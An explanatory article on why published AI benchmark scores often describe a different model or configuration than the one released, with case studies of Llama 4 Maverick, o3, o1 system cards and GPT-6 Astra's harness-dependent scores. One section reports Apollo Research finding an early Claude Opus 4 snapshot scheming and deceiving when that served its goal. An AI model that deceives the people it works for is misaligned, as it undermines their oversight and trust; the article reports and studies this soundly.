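# When the AI model that was benchmarked is not the model that was released

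## What a benchmark score measures and what "the model" refers to

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish benchmark scores to show what a new model can do. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model solved. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. In Terminal-Bench, it carries out jobs by typing commands into a computer.

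A published benchmark score describes one system, set up in one way, on the day it was tested. The score usually appears next to a product name, and most readers take it as a fact about the product. A mismatch occurs when users get a different system under the same name.

### Who runs benchmarks and who relies on them

Developers publish the most visible scores on the day they release a model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 11 developers' announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 and counted 231 benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so two rivals' announcements may have few in common. Baack and colleagues also think developers probably don't publish every test they ran, and describe the published ones as a curated subset.

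The group that owns a benchmark often keeps a public ranking, or leaderboard, and sometimes does the grading. Independent testers include Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from leaderboards and primary sources. Another tester, the firm Artificial Analysis, averages nine benchmarks, five of them private, into a single index, according to its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Governments test models too. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that uses data the models have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

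Benchmark results are meant partly for buyers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, mentions procurement as a decision that good evaluations inform. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluations also inform regulators' assessments and scientific claims about what models can do. Investors have a stake too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that crediting a score to the wrong cause distorts decisions about which models to fund and deploy.

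Reuel and colleagues collected 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks, and only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them.

### The parts of a tested configuration

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so a model with different weights is a different model. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is one saved state of the weights. A variant is a snapshot that the developer has trained or tuned differently from others with the same product name.

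A product name does not always refer to one fixed snapshot. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point at a new snapshot. OpenAI released or updated the snapshot behind the alias "chat-latest" four times between 5 May and 6 August 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It can be hard to tell from a name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot.

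The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the weights that supplies the model with prompts, memory and tools during a test and collects its answers. The system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before the task. Tools might include a web search or a program that runs code. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation the model may use before it answers, and the default is often not the highest level. For example, Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 57 at "Max" effort and lists its default as medium.

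The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets at each task and which version of the benchmark to use. Versions can differ a good deal. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, at 40% or more. Testers may also run only part of a version. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with infrastructure.

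Suppose a company sells a model called Larch, and someone tests it on 100 programming tasks. At ordinary settings, Larch solves 40 of the tasks every time, 30 about half the time and 30 never, so a single run scores about 55%. If the tester raises the reasoning effort to maximum and Larch then solves 20 of the middle 30 tasks every time, the score rises to 65%. If the tester instead keeps the ordinary effort but allows five attempts at each task, and counts a task as solved if any attempt works, the score rises to about 69%. This is because Larch fails a task it solves half the time only if all five independent attempts fail, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so it solves about 29 of those 30 tasks.

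| | Ordinary run | More effort | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | April snapshot | April snapshot | April snapshot |
| System prompt | standard | standard | standard |
| Harness | plain | plain | plain |
| Tools | code runner | code runner | code runner |
| Reasoning effort | medium | **maximum** | medium |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | **5, any success counts** |
| Benchmark version | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
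| Score | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Each of these numbers is a correct score for "Larch". A customer who opens the app at its default settings gets the system that scored 55%. The 69% score is a poor guide for her because the benchmark's grader can identify which of the five attempts worked, and she may not be able to.

The table omits some parts of a real configuration. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks under six limits on computing resources, and success rates rose as the limits loosened. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through a reseller, one host never received the reasoning-effort setting, and all three effort levels performed the same.

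Systems with the same weights can also score differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards around the same weights. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 at 84.3. Fable 5 scores lower because its safety filter sometimes hands a task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. Users interact with the deployed system, which consists of the snapshot together with its system prompt, filters, routing and settings.

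### How much the harness matters

Researchers disagree about how much a score depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues think that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 percentage points under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it switched from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

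In other measurements, the choice of harness had a smaller effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on testing infrastructure, covers eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and reports that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), changing the harness barely affected the accuracy of two of the three models, but the third lost 5.8 to 7.5 points under one harness.

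Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A comparison that includes both weak and strong models will almost inevitably show a large spread between them, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that noise is also a problem, because many comparisons rest on single runs and so can't show how much a score varies by chance. It finds real harness effects, but their direction differs between models.

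Extreme differences between test setups are easy to produce if you look for them. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that one model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% or 89% depending on the test configuration, with the same weights and questions. Epoch AI found much less variation when it changed the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on so short a test. The harness probably makes little difference to most scores and a great deal to some. A buyer using one model in one setup cannot tell from the average effect how much the harness matters in her case.

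### Four ways a mismatch arises

A developer may benchmark unreleased weights, meaning a snapshot or variant of the model that it never ships. In April 2025, for example, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a chatbot-ranking score earned by a specially tuned version.

A benchmark may test the released weights under special settings, with more effort, a custom harness or fewer restrictions than users get. The harness and settings are therefore worth checking for a figure such as the 99.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games.

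In *best-of-N selection*, the developer tests N variants or N complete runs and publishes only the best result. This differs from the five attempts in the Larch example, where the same rule applied to every task and was shown in the table. Because scores vary by chance, the best result is usually a bit lucky, and a new run of the same system will tend to score lower.

A score may be accurate on the day of the test, but the developer can later change the product by pointing an alias at a new snapshot or altering the software around an unchanged snapshot. Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model ID constant but says that updates to its request router, safety filters or sampling software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour but that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. Later changes can also help the user.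 On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how the model handled images and told customers that some results might improve.

Several of these problems can affect the same score. For example, a developer might pick the best of ten private variants, run it at maximum effort, and replace the released model a month later.

### Contamination is a separate problem

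A score can mislead even when the tested and released systems are identical. If the training data contained the test questions, which is called contamination, the model may have memorised answers it could not have worked out. The score then overstates how well the model can answer new questions.

Rerunning the original questions on the released model will usually reveal a score inflated by the use of an unreleased variant, because the released model will do worse. A contaminated model will do as well as before, so only fresh questions will expose the contamination. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) make a similar distinction in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*: "Contamination explains levels; under-specification explains spread." By under-specification they mean that a report leaves out parts of the configuration, so two teams testing nominally the same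 model get different numbers.

Both problems appear in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but discloses that it ran the test without the production model's safeguards. This is a mismatch between what was tested and what was released. The post also raises the concern that exposure to historical flaws may have affected benchmark results. This is a contamination concern, and it would remain even if OpenAI had run the test with the safeguards on.

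### Two terms from medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with results that are individually accurate but misleading as a set. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. For example, a company might run four trials of an antidepressant and publish only the two that favour the drug. Outcome switching means reporting a different measure of success from the one named before the study began. In one of those trials, the company might plan to measure depression, find no effect, and report better sleep as the main result. Trial registries make both practices easier to catch because they are public, dated records of what each study planned to measure.

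Best-of-N selection is a form of selective reporting. A developer does something similar to outcome switching when it plans to judge a model on one benchmark but leads the announcement with another after seeing the scores.

### Innocent, careless or deliberate

A mismatch does not require bad faith. For its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI openly takes each model's highest score across effort levels and hosts to capture the upper end of what the model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends adjusting prompts and effort to bring out a model's abilities, and recording every setting tried and discarded. A developer who follows the advice on tuning but not on record-keeping can publish a score obtained with special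 settings without meaning to mislead anyone.

Even well-staffed companies can label benchmark results carelessly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and changed the effort level for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". A deliberate mismatch would look much the same to readers, because a developer that tuned a variant to score well with a benchmark's judges, knowing that customers would get something else, would also publish a number next to a product name.

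Benchmark reports mostly omit the details that could separate these cases. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 results for a minimal set of the facts needed to repeat a test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside reports filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' reports filled in 0.0%. The database draws on leaderboards and test logs, so it might count a setting as missing even if the developer disclosed it somewhere in a long PDF, where a reader would also have trouble finding it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon examining two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They established that the harnesses differed but still could not decide which score to cite.

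Independent reruns settle some doubts about reported scores. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores for a selection of top models with its own runs and found no significant differences. But GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, and its 198 questions are too few to detect a small inflation. Testers also need to know which model is answering, and outside testers of Claude Fable 5 often did not. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system refused some of their prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

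## Scores from model versions that were never released

If a developer changes a model's weights between the test and the release, customers can't recreate the tested system by changing settings. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, and OpenAI with o3, which it announced in December 2024 and released the following April. Meta entered a specially tuned model in a chatbot ranking and released a different one. OpenAI's case is less simple because, besides changing the weights, it cut the computation available to the model, and one of the benchmarks had changed by the time outsiders could test the product.

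### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model that anyone could download. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's launch announcement, said that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. It also said the model was good value for money, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same phrase in a launch post that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced.

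On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 20 points above should win about 53%. LMArena has no answer key, so a model can win votes with friendly or well-laid-out answers as well as with correct ones.

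The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the 1417 rating put Maverick in second place. But people who tried the released model found that it behaved quite differently from the one on LMArena. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the difference persisted even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt, which made a simple configuration error a less likely explanation. TechCrunch was the first to report that Meta's own materials described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality". The Verge repeated this finding in a passage quoted by the blogger mjtsai in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

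LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a custom model tuned to appeal to human voters.

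LMArena's style control is a statistical adjustment meant to remove the effect of features such as length and formatting. With this adjustment, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, after LMArena had tested it. Length and formatting probably don't explain all of the experimental version's advantage, since it still ranked fifth after the adjustment. Voters may also have liked its tone, which is harder to adjust for.

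Maverick's fall of thirty places may overstate the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often had very close ratings, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A modest loss of votes can therefore move a model down many places. Still, Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above the released Maverick, and most of the models above it had been out for some time. Someone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have got a chatbot that voters liked less than several older ones.

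### Meta's defence and LeCun's account

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta responded by saying it had been experimenting. Meta's announcement did use the word "experimental", in a bullet point about Llama 4 Maverick. But two bullet points later, Meta invited readers to download Llama 4 Maverick without warning them that the download was a different model.

Meta was clearer about another unreleased model in the same announcement. It said that Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model, was still in training and outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Those scores also came from weights that nobody could download, but Meta published them under a separate name, so nobody could mistake them for Maverick's.

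Al-Dahle also responded to users' complaints about uneven quality, which he attributed to hosting companies that had not yet set the models up properly. He expected this to take several days to fix. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets. The hosting explanation was plausible, since hosts do sometimes misconfigure new models, but it doesn't explain why a model tuned for conversation beat one that wasn't. Even if the denial about test sets is correct, 1417 is not the released Maverick's score.

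Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later made a broader accusation in an interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had raised its scores by choosing a different model depending on the benchmark. If he is right, the problem went beyond LMArena, and Meta may have assembled its table of Maverick scores from several variants, in which case no customer could have had a single model that earned all of them.

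LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving Meta after disagreements about its direction. He had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He doesn't name the benchmarks in the quoted remarks. His account fits what happened on LMArena, but on its own it is weak evidence about any other score.

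Independent tests of the released model give some reassurance about the ordinary benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its index of seven tests, and later 50 after changing how it read multiple-choice answers. DeepSeek's V3 scored 53. This roughly matches Meta's claim of results comparable to DeepSeek's on reasoning and coding. An index could hide an inflated score on one test, but the weights are public, so anyone who doubts a figure can rerun that benchmark. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a survey of the models from January 2026, classes the 1417 rating as a marketing claim to be read separately from the benchmark tables in Meta's documentation.

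Researchers later counted 27 private variants that Meta had tried on LMArena before the launch, which raises the separate problem of best-of-N selection.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but were long hard for AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 before its release and announced the results with OpenAI in December 2024. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. On 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates the cost at $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

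OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private set and got 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort the model returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the lower December result.

The high setting might have come closer, but it produced no usable score. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out, and 82% of those answers were correct. That 82% isn't comparable with the December scores, and it tells us very little about how the model would have done on the other 63 puzzles. ARC Prize explains in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the puzzles that came back first were the easier ones, and it left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard for that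 reason.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the system tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize lists five differences:

1. The production o3 is a different model from o3-preview.
2. It accepts images, whereas o3-preview worked only with text.
3. It doesn't offer the amount of computation that o3-preview had at test time.
4. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 public training set in o3-preview's training. It did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI data, though some indirect exposure is likely because the puzzles are public.
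5. OpenAI tuned the released o3 for chat and product use, which gave it different strengths and weaknesses.

All but the third concern the weights. The published scores don't allow anyone to work out how much each difference lowered the score. o3-preview gained only 12 points from 172 times as much computation, while the released o3 gained 12 points by going from low to medium effort. A little extra computation therefore seems to help a lot at smaller budgets, so the o3-preview result doesn't show that computation mattered less than the weights. The effect of the training data is just as hard to assess. When ARC Prize published the December scores, it said that it had not yet tested a version without ARC training and so couldn't say how much that training had helped.

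ARC Prize handled the mismatch well. It added a note to the top of its December post on the day OpenAI released o3, saying that the released version was different, and published new scores six days later. But readers who saw only the December headline would still have associated "o3" with 75.7% or 87.5%.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's o3 also had very different scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best was about 2%, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Epoch AI tested the released o3 and reported on 18 April 2025 that it had solved about 10%. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

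OpenAI had given some warning in December, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could do a lot of computation before answering. After Epoch AI's result, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the production model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, so benchmark results could differ. Gülen (2025) reports both remarks in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

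Epoch AI suggested several possible causes. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different set of problems. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from a version dated February 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) also stresses that both the model and the test had changed, and advises readers to check version numbers.

The new problems alone probably can't explain the drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If Epoch AI kept all 180 and added 110 that o3 could not solve, the same system would still score about 45 out of 290, or 16%. Epoch AI's figure of about 10% is only 29 correct answers. This calculation assumes that OpenAI used the 180-problem version and that the new version kept the old problems. If either assumption is wrong, the question set could explain more of the drop.

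Computation is a better explanation for the gap on FrontierMath. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which Gülen notes matched the 10% that Epoch AI later found. So the unreleased model, using less computation, seems to have done about as well in December as the released model did in April. If this isn't a coincidence, the change of weights made little difference on FrontierMath, and most of the gap already existed in December between two ways of running the same system. ARC-AGI-1 may well be different, because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on material from that benchmark.

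| | Announced result | Released version | Different weights? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 1417, 2nd place | 32nd place | Yes: a custom model tuned for human voters | None needed to explain the fall |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% | Yes: OpenAI confirmed it | Less computation, also confirmed; its share of the gap is unknown |
| o3 on FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% | Almost certainly, since the score came from a pre-release version | Computation probably matters most; a different harness is possible; the changed problems probably explain only part |

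On Epoch AI's April tests, the smaller and cheaper o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, so a customer who picked o3 for mathematics because of the December announcement would have paid more for the model that scored lower on this benchmark. Neither o3 figure is comparable with current scores, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's many errors in June 2026, which raised scores across the board. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the main set.

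When OpenAI released o3, it published new scores and disclosed that it had run the models at high reasoning effort (OpenAI, 2025). It updated the results on two benchmarks that involve images the same day, because the system prompt had changed since the original tests. A developer can evidently update a score quickly to match the product when it wants to, at least on a benchmark that is cheap to rerun.

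### Safety tests on earlier snapshots

Developers also test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they publish the results in a document called a system card. Some of these tests take weeks and depend on outside experts, and the developer may keep training the model during that time. Part of the card may therefore describe an earlier version that was never released.

OpenAI's card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, is an example. The PDF version, *o1 System Card* (2024), covers "the full family of o1 models" and warns that the production model's exact numbers "may vary slightly". The web version (OpenAI, 2024) names two snapshots. OpenAI tested refusals, jailbreaks and similar behaviour on the release snapshot. It used a near-final snapshot for outside red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and for its "preparedness" evaluations, which cover abilities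 such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI said that further training had improved how the model followed instructions and formats, that the base model was the same, and that it had judged the earlier results still applicable.

OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. If the near-final snapshot was less capable than the released model, the evaluations could have missed a danger that the released model posed.

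Readers noticed the problem because o1 seemed to do worse than its preview version on some of the tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the preparedness evaluations on an earlier snapshot that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better. He wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this more clearly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that this defeated the purpose of the card, which was to check whether o1 was dangerous. He found the results less reassuring if the released model was more capable than the one tested.

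According to the web version of the card, OpenAI ran the refusal tests on the released o1. Mowshowitz supposed that these tests, like the preparedness evaluations, had used an older snapshot, and he blamed that for the lack of improvement over o1-preview. But the lack of improvement was real, since the released o1 gave safe answers 92% of the time on the harder refusal test, against 93.4% for o1-preview. His criticism of the preparedness evaluations is better supported. He did not think o1 was likely to be in the "high" risk category, but he worried that the same mistakes could one day put a highly dangerous model in the "medium" one.

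OpenAI's next card of this kind, the *o3-mini System Card*, states more precisely which version each test used. OpenAI ran the red teaming and two persuasion studies on a near-final snapshot and everything else on the final model. It had tested o1 in much the same way, but this time readers could tell which results came from the released model.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an outside group that studies whether models deceive the people they work for, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found behaviour so bad that it advised against deployment. Anthropic published the advice in its own system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it when the model was released in May 2025.

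According to *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But when deception would help it reach a goal, the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed the findings "largely but not entirely" to a fault in the early snapshot, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests involved system prompts, and Apollo ran them before Anthropic had dealt with the fault.

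This explanation is reasonable, and it means that Apollo's results are a poor guide to the released Opus 4. But it also means that there is no comparable result from Apollo for the released model. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. The commenter liked the card overall and thought that companies that admit no such risks are far worse.

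A second test would also have helped show what caused the model's deception. When a model obeys almost any harmful system prompt, testers can't easily tell which of its deceptions come from that obedience. Fixing the obedience might have removed nearly all the deception, or it might have left a subtler kind that Apollo had no chance to see. Anthropic did its own work on the subject and, for the first time, included a detailed alignment assessment in a system card (Anthropic, 2025). But Apollo's test did not give readers an outside opinion on the final model.

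### Why a safety test may use a different version on purpose

A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has good reason to test it without safeguards. Users find ways around filters and refusals, and someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. If a version that never refuses can't help with a dangerous task, the same model with safeguards is very unlikely to be able to. OpenAI said it aimed to test the "worst known case" for o1, and it used special training, harnesses and prompts to bring out the model's abilities.

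Reporting the highest score over several snapshots follows the same reasoning. Suppose the makers of Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier example, decide that a score of 50% on a test of dangerous laboratory skills would call for stricter protections. They test three snapshots without safeguards:

| Snapshot | Score without safeguards |
|---|---|
| January | 31% |
| February | 44% |
| April (released) | 38% |

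If they report 44%, they overstate the released model's ability by six points, but this makes the conclusion that Larch is below the limit safer. Luck also inflates the best of several scores, which makes the conclusion safer still.

The same number would mislead a customer. A laboratory that wants help with legitimate research would be buying the April snapshot, which scored 38%, and with the safeguards on, the model might refuse many of those tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score, from a run without the production safeguards, is also informative about what the model could do if misused, but a security team can't assume that the product will do the same work for it.

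The cautious reading also depends on which snapshots the developer includes. If Larch's developer had tested only the January version and reported 31%, that score would not have been an upper limit, because later training could have taken the April version past 50%. o1 has the same problem. OpenAI said the released model followed instructions better than the snapshot in the preparedness evaluations, and a model that follows instructions better may also do better on tests of dangerous skills. In a passage of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described the results as a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or further training might bring out more than its testers had seen.

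A test of how often a model refuses harmful requests should leave the safeguards in place, so it has to use the released weights with the product's system prompt and filters. It is less clear which version to test for deception. An early snapshot may deceive more often than the release, as Anthropic believed of Opus 4, or less often, and a developer can't know which without testing both. The highest rate of deception across all snapshots is a useful warning about what the training process can produce, but someone deciding whether to give the released model access to company email needs the rate for that model.

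A system card should therefore say, for each result, which snapshot was tested and what state its safeguards were in. STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, has a rule on naming the tested version. With that information, an outsider could have seen immediately that o1's preparedness scores came from a weaker model than the one OpenAI was selling, and asked the company to rerun at least a few of the tests on the released model.

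## Scores from the released model run with special settings

A developer can release the exact weights it tested and still publish a score that many customers will never reproduce, because the score also depends on how the tester ran the model. For example, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The model's best scores were 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

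### How the harness decides what a model remembers

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed.

A language model retains nothing between requests. Before each action, the harness sends it a block of text, which is its only record of the game so far. Models like Astra also write private reasoning before they act. The harness's developer must decide what to do with this reasoning after each action, and what to cut when the record gets too long.

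GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

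OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its API, the interface developers' software uses to access its models. One setting keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores with each harness

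ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on its semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and preserves the visible notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each effort level:

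| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

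Astra's two headline scores were measured at different effort levels, 62.7% at max and 99.9% at high, so the 37.2-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses is 35.9 points at max and larger than the headline gap at every other level, reaching 80.5 points.

Reasoning effort made a big difference to scores with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. This may be because a model that reasons longer each turn can reconstruct information it has lost, and it loses less with the adapter. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort under the Standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning puts more of its reasoning into the visible notes, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so chance could also play a part, and the 1.3 points between high and max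 effort with the adapter may mean nothing.

The adapter runs scored higher and also cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, they used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. o3-preview had needed far more computation to raise its score on ARC-AGI-1, but Astra needed less because it didn't have to keep repeating its work.

### What OpenAI announced and then revised

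OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch post. The results table listed it beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra's harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but not that the other models had run without those changes.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. It would be fairer to compare the 99.9% with Sol's 38.3%, though the 38.3% comes from the public games.

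OpenAI also changed several scores after publishing the post. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it for reasons it said were unrelated to the scores, and republished it that afternoon with five metrics changed. It later reversed some of the changes:

| Score in the post | First version | Republished version | Later versions |
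|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |

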